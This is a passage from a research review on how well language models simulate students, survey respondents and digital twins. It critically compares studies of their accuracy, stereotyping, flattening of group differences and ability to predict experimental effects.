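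Claude's reversed gap amounts to about one question in 28 and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). It also disappeared when Suresh added some randomness to the model's choice of words. When Suresh repeated the test with 45 personas and 54 questions, the poorer students again scored higher, this time by a statistically significant margin. However, the 45 personas included the original 15, and Suresh ran the larger test only without randomness, as when the reversal first appeared. The grouping is also questionable, since one of the "high-status" students, Maya, comes from a low-income household. Suresh suggests that Claude's training taught it to avoid stereotypes about poor students, but did not test this. The reversal matters less than Claude's overall accuracy. Claude answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly in the larger test, so neither its rich nor its poor students resembled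 real ones.

The same personas also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as how much financial risk they would take and how they would spend a windfall. All three models' answers differed clearly between personas overall, although about half the questions showed no significant difference. The average effect sizes of 0.52 to 0.58 exaggerate the differences, because with only 15 personas and four possible answers, one of the measures behind these averages would be around 0.4 by chance. Suresh concludes that models keep to a persona unless the question has a correct answer. But the study has no human answers to the preference questions, so the differences between personas could be realistic or just stereotypes.

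Suresh's study also did not include a prompt known to lower a model's score. The description of Emma mentions her trouble with algebra, but Suresh did not compare it with, for example, a prompt that directly asks the model to make the mistakes she would make. GPT-5 may have been unable to play a weak student, or it may have interpreted the prompt as a request to solve the problems.

### Asking for mistakes

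Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tried several ways of getting a model to make mistakes. They used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 and told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in their benchmark got 69 per cent of the answers right, while the models got 96 to 99 per cent. The more capable models scored highest and so were the least realistic.

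They then tested other methods on two of the models. The table shows how far each average score was from the pupils' average, and how closely the ranking of questions by difficulty matched the pupils' (a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B: distance in points | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: distance in points | Llama: order of difficulty | Gemini: order of difficulty |
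|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 27.9 | 28.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 27.7 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Correct answers made wrong at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Answers from four noted facts | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For comparison, a second group of real pupils was 2.6 points from the first, with a correlation of 0.85.

The request for mistakes had almost no effect on Llama but largely worked on Gemini. One of Suresh's recommendations is to put hard problems in surveys to expose language models posing as people, but anyone using a model like Gemini could get past such a check by asking it for some wrong answers.

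In the most successful method, the model read the text, noted at most four facts, and answered from its notes alone. This brought the average score within 4 points of the pupils' for these two models and within 13 points for the other four. The results were about as good when Balog and Bakken kept four facts at random from a list of twelve, so the improvement came mainly from limiting how much the model could remember. However, the simulated pupils still found different questions hard from the real pupils. Random guessing matched the pupils' order of difficulty about as well as the best method in the table (0.32), probably because guessers do worst on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest.

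Withholding information works only for information that the prompt would supply. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge that models gain in training in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* They paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Personas told they had never heard of a real item always denied knowing it. Yet across five models, they rated real items with favourable facts on record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Some of this gap may arise because real names sound better, and the study has no ratings from people who don't know the items. Still, as with Isolde Varne's interviews, what a persona says about itself poorly predicts how it will behave.

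### Correcting a simulated pupil

Teachers and tutoring programs can practise on simulated pupils, but only if the pupils keep a misunderstanding until someone clears it up. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will think that 82 − 25 is 63. An explanation of borrowing should help this pupil more than advice about a different mistake, or simply hearing that 63 is wrong. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, measured this with a score:

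S = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

F_T is how often the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after the right explanation. F_M is the rate after an explanation of some other mistake, and F_G is the rate after the pupil is told only that the answer is wrong. For the largest of the seven models, these rates on arithmetic problems were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, so S was about 0.02. No model had an S above 0.14, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback fitted its reasoning. The models seem to have responded to any correction by solving the problem afresh.

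The task was harder because the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. But in a further test, several of the stronger models first explained the wrong answer in a way that fitted the misconception, and still gave it up after any correction. A more serious limitation is that the study included no real pupils. Some children would surely check their work and find the right answer after hearing that 63 is wrong, so a faithful simulation might not have a very high S.

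Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children, chosen because the child had said something that did not fit its profile. Knowledge or methods the child should not have had accounted for 37 to 67 per cent of these lapses, depending on the lesson. The researchers then repeated some of the teachers' questions that had led to such lapses. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 went wrong again in 62 per cent of cases when it saw only the question, and in 88 per cent when it saw the original conversation first. Part of this increase is to be expected, because the model had already gone wrong in these conversations. When it generated new versions of its earlier replies, the figure was 70 per cent.

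More capable models generally had fewer lapses in this study, but in the other two they were less realistic. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' profiles list what the child knows, what it gets wrong and how it reasons, and a stronger model may follow such a list better. If the prompt gives only an age or a wrong answer, the model has less to follow and may seem more able than the person it is playing. More reasoning effort did not help, and it slightly increased lapses in conversations.

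Further training has helped more than prompting. Do and colleagues trained a small model on examples of pupils who changed their answer only after the right explanation. This training raised S by 0.56 on arithmetic and by 0.25 on a set of real test questions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples to a specification, so the model learned how a pupil is supposed to react.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on real records of many students' work, and then on those of one student at a time. In chess, it predicted a player's exact move 52 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, where it predicted a student's answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent.

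Yang and colleagues also report that after guidance from a tutor, their simulated chess players found the recommended move 91 per cent of the time. They count this as a success, but a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so nobody knows how often the real players would have followed it. They also did not test irrelevant guidance. The high figure could therefore partly reflect the readiness to accept correction that Do and colleagues regard as a failure.

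### Conversations with little conflict

People also contradict one another and change the subject. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. They had eight models produce 4,400 group chats, most with two to eight characters, on topics such as whether national security requires government surveillance. They compared these with two collections of chats between pairs of paid online workers.

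In half the chats, the model invented the characters' roles. The prompt asked for ordinary roles that followed the real social distribution, but between 27 and 62 per cent of the invented characters were professionals, such as teachers and engineers, compared with 10 per cent of the world's workers. At most 6 per cent were farm workers or labourers, compared with 40 per cent of workers worldwide. Some of this gap may come from using the global workforce as the benchmark, since the prompt did not specify a country and farm work is much rarer in rich countries.

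The simulated chats were also more repetitive than the human ones. Successive messages were closer in meaning, and subjects raised in the first seven turns had a more lasting influence. The characters used fewer words of disagreement and negation. Their tone was also more positive, except that the tone of OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from that of one of the human collections. In the one model that Bian and colleagues tested with up to 32 characters, chats became steadily more cheerful as groups grew beyond five. They call the overall result a "Utopian illusion". By contrast, when someone breaks a norm, models predict too much punishment from others.

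The size of the illusion is less certain than its direction. Bian and colleagues emphasise statistical significance, but with almost 500,000 messages even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The online workers were strangers with nothing at stake, and were probably more polite to each other than a family or a town council would be. Models may therefore fall further short of real conflict than the comparison suggests. Since the workers chatted in pairs, the study also has no human benchmark for larger groups. A fairer test would give people and models the same roles, group sizes and topics, and something to quarrel over, such as a budget to divide.

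### Whether training for correct and pleasant answers is the cause

Bian and colleagues suspect that the agreeable tone comes from the part of post-training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. In two public collections of such ratings, the preferred answers were more positive in tone than the others and closer in meaning to the question. This fits their explanation, but they describe the evidence as correlational and did not show that these ratings had shaped the models they tested. Suresh similarly attributes the perfect test scores to training that rewards the correct answer regardless of who is supposed to be giving it.

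Some of the evidence points to the original training text instead. Professionals account for 52 per cent of the occupation mentions that Bian and colleagues counted in Google Books, and farm workers and labourers for 2 per cent, so a model could have learned its idealised roles from books. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without post-training also have difficulty ignoring their knowledge. They reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. In the chats, o3 sounded most like people. If learning from ratings were the only cause, InstructGPT, an early model that Bian and colleagues describe as having limited alignment to human values, should have sounded more like people than o3 did.

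To settle the question, a researcher could make three copies of one text predictor. The first would get the usual training, which rewards correct and pleasant answers. The second would get the same amount of training, but with rewards for matching what real people of a given description had said, whether or not it was right or friendly. The third would get no further training. All three would then take Emma's test and join the same group discussions. If the usual rewards are the cause, only the first copy should solve nearly everything and agree with nearly everyone. If the third did so too, the cause would lie in the text the predictor originally learned from. A pure text predictor does not reliably follow instructions, so all three would need the task as a document to continue, such as a half-finished answer sheet that contains Emma's earlier mistakes.

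## Demographic groups and individuals in simulated opinion surveys

Opinion surveys should suit language models better than Emma's mathematics test, because most survey questions have no correct answer for a model to reveal. A synthetic respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey or experiment in place of a person. The prompt usually lists a few facts about the person, such as age, education and party, and then asks the question. Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in 2023. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), they gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of Americans, and it reproduced broad patterns in political survey data. This raised the hope of replacing surveys that take months and cost thousands of dollars with ones that take minutes. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) that the early successes mostly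 concerned single questions or one or two comparisons between groups.

Language models may misrepresent demographic groups for two reasons. First, people seldom say who they are when they write. A product review, for example, rarely mentions the reviewer's religion or income. Text that does name a group may well have been written by an outsider, so a model prompted with the group's name may draw more on text about the group than on text by its members, and give an outsider's impression of them. Second, training rewards a model for predicting likely words, which favours what a typical member would say over what less typical members would say.

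Wang, Shan and Ku explain in *Necessary for What?* (2026) that researchers use "flattening" for two errors. A model may portray the members of one group as more alike than they are, or it may understate the differences between groups. Stereotyping here means treating group membership as a better guide to someone's opinions than it is. A model that makes all Catholics sound alike and all atheists sound alike can stereotype both groups even if it understates how much the two groups differ.

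### Giving every group the same answer

For demographic groups, the average-answer baseline predicts the survey's overall average for every group. This requires no knowledge of how groups differ, so a model used to simulate a group's answers should at least beat it. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, from health to crime, and the groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than the baseline.

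An invented example shows how a model can do worse than something so crude. Suppose a survey asks whether people can see a doctor within a week, and three groups of equal size answer as follows.

| | University degree | School diploma | No diploma | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 66% | 58% | 50% | |
| Average-answer baseline | 58% | 58% | 58% | 5.3 points |
| Model | 76% | 58% | 40% | 6.7 points |

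The model gets the overall average and the order of the groups exactly right. It still does worse than the baseline because it makes the differences 2.25 times too large. In the formula used earlier for countries, a model with compression c and pattern correlation r has a smaller error than the baseline only if

c < 2r

A model that predicts differences between groups at half their real size beats the baseline if its pattern correlation is above 0.25. If it predicts them at 1.5 times their real size, the correlation must be above 0.75, and if it more than doubles them, it loses even with a perfect correlation. A model can therefore lose to the baseline and still capture some of how groups differ.

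In Ratto's results, the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced the pattern of which groups differ most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This may be partly because any model that leans towards the national average will be less accurate about groups whose opinions lie far from it, even if the model contains no particular prejudice.

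### Lookup tables and regressions

A tougher comparison uses real data on how groups answer. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that finds people with the same demographics in one half of a survey and returns their most common answer. They compared it with four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and on 16 questions about values asked in 63 countries. The table below shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer when the models had to give a single answer.

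| | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The best models roughly tied with the lookup table on American attitudes, but a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2 per cent. All four models did far worse than the table on the international questions, which fits how poorly they captured differences between countries. Every model did worse than the table even with credit for near misses.

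The comparison is harsh on the models because the lookup table uses thousands of real answers to the same question, which nobody has for a new question. The result shows how little the models capture about individuals beyond their demographics, but a company with a new question can't use the table instead.

The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, especially when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each option instead of one answer. On the American questions, asking for probabilities reduced the distance from the real distribution from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 means the distributions are identical. A researcher who checked only this distance would conclude that the simulation worked.

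Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a similar comparison on employees in Lithuania, whose language makes up little of the text models learn from. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real employees and had the models answer 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. A combined score measured how well each set of answers preserved the spread, the correlations and four other properties of the human data. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical model with no knowledge of language, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

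This study produced one of the most encouraging results for role conditioning. When the researchers changed only the person's role at work in the profile, the models' answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between employees in different roles. Changing education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, and changing gender barely moved them. The models came close to passing the fifth test of faithfulness. However, the human figures compare different people, and real managers differ from their staff in more than their role. The sample of 263 is also too small to measure such differences precisely.

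The simulated answers were much less realistic in other ways. A simulated employee's answers varied less from question to question than a real employee's (a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19). When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the simulated answers and applied it to real employees, its predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the average. A regression fitted to human answers explained 28 per cent of the variation.

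### The Pew Research Center's digital twins

These tests gave the models mostly demographic facts. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's recorded answers, which should make it less dependent on stereotypes. In 2026 the Pew Research Center built twins of members of the large panel of Americans it regularly surveys. Wang and colleagues describe how a language model received each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person. Pew could compare the twins' answers with the panel's.

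Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers appear nearly universal.

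A political lean in the models could explain the errors for Republicans, but not so easily those for Black adults, most of whom vote Democratic. Another possible explanation is that the models rely on labels. Many Black Democrats are more religious and less liberal than the typical Democrat, so a model that answered mainly from the party label would misjudge them too. Testing this would require comparing errors for Black Democrats and other Democrats on questions where the two groups' views differ.

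In its answers to readers' questions about polling, the Pew Research Center says that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but that the point of a poll is to ask real people. Pew has a stake in this question because its work depends on interviewing people, though its stake differs from that of a company that sells surveys.

### Why some studies find exaggerated differences and others find shrunken ones

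Wang and colleagues also used data from Pew's panel, collected in a survey about economic inequality, but found the opposite of Pew's result. Even with a respondent's own profile in the prompt, the median model produced differences between groups only about a fifth as large as those in the survey. They got the same figure from a second American survey, on national identity and citizenship. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found gaps between groups two to four times too large.

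Simulated surveys can distort differences between groups partly because of how models choose answers. Suppose 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men support a policy, and a model estimates both figures correctly. If it gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their sex, all the women support the policy and none of the men do, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the figures are instead 70 and 60 per cent, every simulated person supports the policy and the gap disappears. Always choosing the most likely answer therefore exaggerates a difference when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent and erases it when they fall on the same side.

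Picking the likeliest answer would produce both faults that Pew found in its twins, which had to give one answer to each question, as a person would. Wang and colleagues avoided this distortion by recording the probability the model gave to every option and averaging these across each group. The remaining differences between groups were too small. But single answers can't fully explain the stereotyping, because Chen and colleagues also found it when their models gave probabilities.

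The choice of measure matters too. Chen and colleagues mainly measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between the groups' averages, and W is the variance within groups. The share can rise because the groups move apart, which increases B, or because people within each group become more alike, which reduces W. In the following invented example, two equally large groups rate their confidence in banks from 1 to 5.

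| | Average, group 1 | Average, group 2 | Standard deviation within groups | Gap | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Model | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10% |

The model halves the gap between the groups but more than triples the share of variation in answers that group membership explains, because it removes most of the disagreement within each group. Researchers could therefore truthfully report either that the model flattens group differences or that it stereotypes people, depending on which measure they used.

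Some of the effects Chen and colleagues report are too large to leave any such ambiguity. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 per cent among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were 10 per cent among real Americans and 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones. Their typical results are less secure, because they calculated the human share from the full survey but used only about 100 simulated respondents per question, and small samples inflate this measure. If k groups do not differ, n answers will still give an expected share of (k − 1)/(n − 1). With seven groups and 100 answers this is 6 per cent, while the median excess over the human share on the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points. Small samples also inflate the gap between the most and least supportive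 groups.

How well models reproduce group differences also depends on the topic. Wang and colleagues divided their questions on inequality into those about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should do. They counted a model as reproducing a group difference if it showed a reliable difference of at least 5 points in the right direction. The median model reproduced 76 per cent of the differences in circumstances but only 22 per cent of those in attitudes. A regression fitted to other panel members' answers reproduced 92 per cent and 77 per cent respectively, so the differences in attitudes were predictable from the same information.

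Ratto's results complicate this division because the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience. Perhaps models preserve the circumstances that follow obviously from a label. For example, rich people own more shares, a fact that appears in plenty of text. But access to a doctor depends on where someone lives, their insurance and much else that a short profile leaves out.

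The last factor is the model. Wang and colleagues drew their main results from eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each of the five families they tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences. Chen and colleagues found that more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. Both results make sense if more capable models produce larger differences between groups. This would improve accuracy where a small model understates the real differences and reduce it where the small model already overstates them. But Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so no single correction would work for all of them.

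### Whether an answer comes from the label or the person

A company that builds synthetic respondents from real people's records may check whether they reproduce known group differences. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment to test how much this check proves. For each of 1,000 panel members, they gave a model eight of the person's earlier answers and then either no profile, the person's own profile of 15 demographic facts, or the profile of another member chosen at random.

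With answers alone, the median model reproduced 23 per cent of the real group differences. Adding the person's own profile raised this to 42 per cent, while adding a stranger's profile lowered it to 12 per cent. However, the model may not have needed accurate information about each person. When Wang and colleagues regrouped the answers produced with strangers' profiles by the profile in the prompt instead of by the real respondent, those answers reproduced 36 per cent of the differences.

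Americans who earn $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely than those who earn $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account. When simulated respondents received random profiles, the median model's answers differed by 51 points between the higher and lower income labels. Grouped by the real respondents' incomes, the same answers differed by 2 points. The eight earlier answers, which came from the real person, had almost no effect.

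A synthetic panel can therefore reproduce known group differences by giving the answers associated with its labels. When the labels were wrong, the regression also followed them, but it drew more on the earlier answers. It reproduced 27 per cent of the differences between the real groups, compared with 12 per cent for the median model.

The worst errors concerned religion and ethnic origin. Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement. Seven of the eleven models reversed this difference when the prompt included religion. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but in seven models the gap was no more than 5 points.

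In the experiment, removing a fact from the profile mainly worsened comparisons based on that fact. When the prompt no longer mentioned religion, the share of religious differences reproduced fell from 23 to 13 per cent, while comparisons based on the remaining facts lost at most 2.5 points. The profile hardly affected the overall results. With the earlier answers alone, between 22 and 51 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the survey, and adding the person's own profile reduced this by less than one point in the median model. A profile from census data did about as well. Adding invented details such as an exact age, an occupation and a city to a made-up persona made the error larger than it was with no profile.

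Average accuracy does not reveal such faults. The profile brought the differences between groups in Llama 3.1 8B's answers an average of 1.9 points closer to the real ones, but it also caused 104 more differences to point in the wrong direction.

### Twins of particular people

Language models can predict a person's answers poorly even when given hundreds of that person's earlier answers instead of eight. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20, a correlation that accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without any information about the person. Their faults included stereotyping,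 too little individuality and excessive rationality. *A Theory of Appropriateness* would predict that hundreds of answers might be enough for a model to distinguish a person from others in the same group, because it attributes the differences between people who share a culture mainly to their memories. In Science News, Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) also reports that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

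A better-known and seemingly far more encouraging figure comes from an earlier project, which built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a twin that gets 68 per cent right has a relative accuracy of 85 per cent.

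Methods that use no information about the individual also score well on this scale. With the same 80 per cent, the lookup table of Chen and colleagues would score 74 and their regression 78, although their ten questions were not the same set. Agreement on popular answers counts towards accuracy even if the twin can't distinguish one person from another. This agreement doesn't raise a correlation, which is one reason the two studies' results seem so far apart. Interviews may also contain better information than questionnaires, and established survey questions may be easier to predict than new ones about hiring algorithms.

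Twins and simpler personas also connect opinions too tightly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents in 28 countries, each built from the recorded attributes of one European Social Survey participant. On 15 attitude questions, people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the synthetic ones along about five. Someone who knew a few of a synthetic respondent's answers could therefore guess most of the others, which is much harder with a real person. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and also finds that personas distort how beliefs fit together.

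Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the same fault in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models as in people, and party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Simulated Republicans are therefore much less likely than real ones to disagree with their party on a single issue.

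Adding randomness, asking for diversity or writing each persona a life story weakened the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. Real people differ from their party in lasting ways, but when Bang and colleagues repeated the survey ten days later with one family of models, the personas' consistency was only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. They got better results by giving each persona stable hidden leanings and then adjusting the answers to match real results for the whole population and for each party. This method was far more consistent than the alternatives, but it requires some of the human data that a simulation is supposed to replace.

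### Favourable results and commercial interests

Market research has produced some of the best results. Researchers from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared synthetic shoppers with real ones in 57 surveys about personal-care products. When models rated their interest in buying a product from 1 to 5, their answers clustered near the middle of the scale. The researchers then had the models describe their interest in words, and converted each description to a rating by comparing it with a reference sentence for each point on the scale. These ratings had a realistic spread and reached about 90 per cent of the consistency of human ratings across repeated surveys.

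Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* found a very different result for coffee drinkers. Synthetic answers about which brands people know, buy and drink were off by an average of 19.8 points, and they greatly overestimated purchases and heavy coffee consumption. The two results can be reconciled, because choosing between product ideas requires only ranking them correctly. A model that overestimates interest in every product by 20 points still ranks them correctly, but it would mislead a company that needs to know how much to produce.

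Simulated samples also preserve some differences between groups. For a European survey on attitudes to AI, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that several models kept age and education groups in much of their real order. The paper treats this as partial agreement that holds for particular questions and uses, since a sample can have a realistic spread of answers and still be wrong on average.

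Human surveys are also imperfect. A study led by Michael Muthukrishna and Ben Warner compared several online survey platforms and found that their estimates of voting differed by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the quotas and questions were identical. Synthetic answers had averages similar to those of real respondents, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. Warner also works for Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences. If two human samples differ by 15 points, a synthetic sample that differs from each by 10 is not necessarily the least accurate of the three.

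Much of the remaining evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest in the results. StatSocial sells digital twins, and its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies. Its prominent example is the presidential election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The twins gave Trump 49.2 per cent and Harris 49.1, each 0.7 points from the actual result. A guess of 50 per cent for each would have missed by 0.1 and 1.6 points, an average of 0.85, so the example is weak evidence for the twins.

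Verasight, which published the coffee study, sells surveys of real people and has reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but it still failed in systematic ways on almost everything else and in results broken down by group. The company suggests treating synthetic samples as predictions of public opinion rather than measurements of it. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, moving to a newer model and adding more information about respondents did not reliably help, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was wrong by 11.3 points.

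An election is a fairer test because neither side can choose the answer afterwards. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for polling averages. The polling averages were more accurate, but 14 races is a small sample, and both typical errors were larger than the margin that decides a close race. Verasight has a commercial interest, but its results are more credible than the StatSocial figure because they agree with Pew's and with those of academic researchers who sell neither kind of survey.

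### What groups lose when a model speaks for them

Synthetic opinion is also reaching government. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes systems that estimate how rural voters would react to a climate law or how a neighbourhood would respond to new zoning rules. Residents whose views are misrepresented this way may be unable to complain, as someone misquoted in a newspaper could, because they may never learn that anyone consulted a model about them.

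Both kinds of error can do harm. If a health department asked synthetic respondents about access to care, and the model erased group differences as in Ratto's results, the department would find no group in special need. If the model exaggerated differences, an organisation could direct its efforts at the wrong people. Chen and colleagues simulated a common business decision, choosing the group with the strongest attitude. The models picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. In up to 41 per cent of cases on values across countries, they also produced a large difference between groups that hardly differ.

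Fairness audits are especially vulnerable to error when a model understates differences between groups. Suppose an employer plans to screen applicants with a questionnaire about attitudes to work, which 60 per cent of one group would pass but only 42 per cent of another. Under a common American rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and here the ratio is 0.70. The employer first tests the questionnaire on synthetic applicants. If the model keeps the overall pass rate but shrinks the difference to a fifth, as in the median result of Wang and colleagues, the pass rates become about 53 and 49 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.93, and the questionnaire passes an audit it should have failed.

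The people whose views models distort most may also give up the most privacy. Wang and colleagues found the largest errors for religion and ethnic origin, which are among the facts that data-protection law protects most strictly. Leaving most facts out of the prompt protects people less than it seems to. Four demographic facts alone uniquely identified 0.1 per cent of Pew's respondents, but adding eight survey answers raised the share to 90 per cent.

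A small human survey can help to correct a simulation. *Beyond the Mean* tests several ways of doing this with a pilot sample from a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, because simulated answers alone had the wrong averages and spread and weakened the links between people's characteristics and their views. However, an ordinary pilot contains too little information about small groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a representative pilot of 200 people includes about ten of its members, and a result of 50 per cent from ten people has a standard error of 16 percentage points. To correct a model's answers for such a group, the researcher would have to recruit many more of its members.

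## Predicting experiments, and the simulated reasonable person in law

Language models are much better at predicting the results of survey experiments than those of opinion surveys. A survey experiment gives some participants a particular message to read first and measures how much it changes their answers. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence. It covers 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered all 70 in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

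### Predicting 469 effects

The economist Bickley explains that GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experiment's messages and questions, and estimated how those people would respond. Ashokkumar and colleagues then calculated the predicted effects by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another, rather than asking GPT-4 to guess the effects directly. For example, if simulated people rate a new tax at 4.6 after reading a message and at 4.2 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4.

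The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means the model puts a random pair of effects in the right order about 82 per cent of the time. But such a pair will usually come from two different experiments, whereas a researcher normally has to choose between messages with the same aim.

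A second archive comes closer to that choice. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many interventions at once. Correlations there were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4's training data might have included the results. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore separately analyzed experiments that had not been published or posted before that data ended, and the correlations remained high. Access to the results also does not guarantee a good prediction, since GPT-4o failed to predict how federal judges had ruled in an experiment that had been public for years.

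In the main archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This is a harder test than the one in the study of American norms, which compared each model with single individuals. Combining the model's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors must have differed somewhat.

An earlier test on a single study had a similar outcome. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked language models and 119 experts to predict the results of an experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

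GPT-4's main fault in the *Nature* study was exaggeration. According to Bickley, it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This does not affect the correlation, but it does affect the model's typical error, which the earlier formula gives as √(1 + c² − 2rc). If the predictions are spread twice as widely as the real effects (c = 2) and r is 0.85, the typical error is 1.26 times the error from predicting the average effect for every message. Halving the predictions reduces it to 0.55 times. A model can therefore be good at choosing a message but worse than a constant guess at predicting how well the message will work, until somebody uses real results to correct the scale of its predictions.

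Exaggeration matters even more when most effects are small. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast 3,068 effects from 39 economics papers, using the descriptions researchers had registered before their trials. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would give a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. A forecaster who doubled a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would have a larger error, 0.1.

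### Why a model can rank messages and misjudge groups

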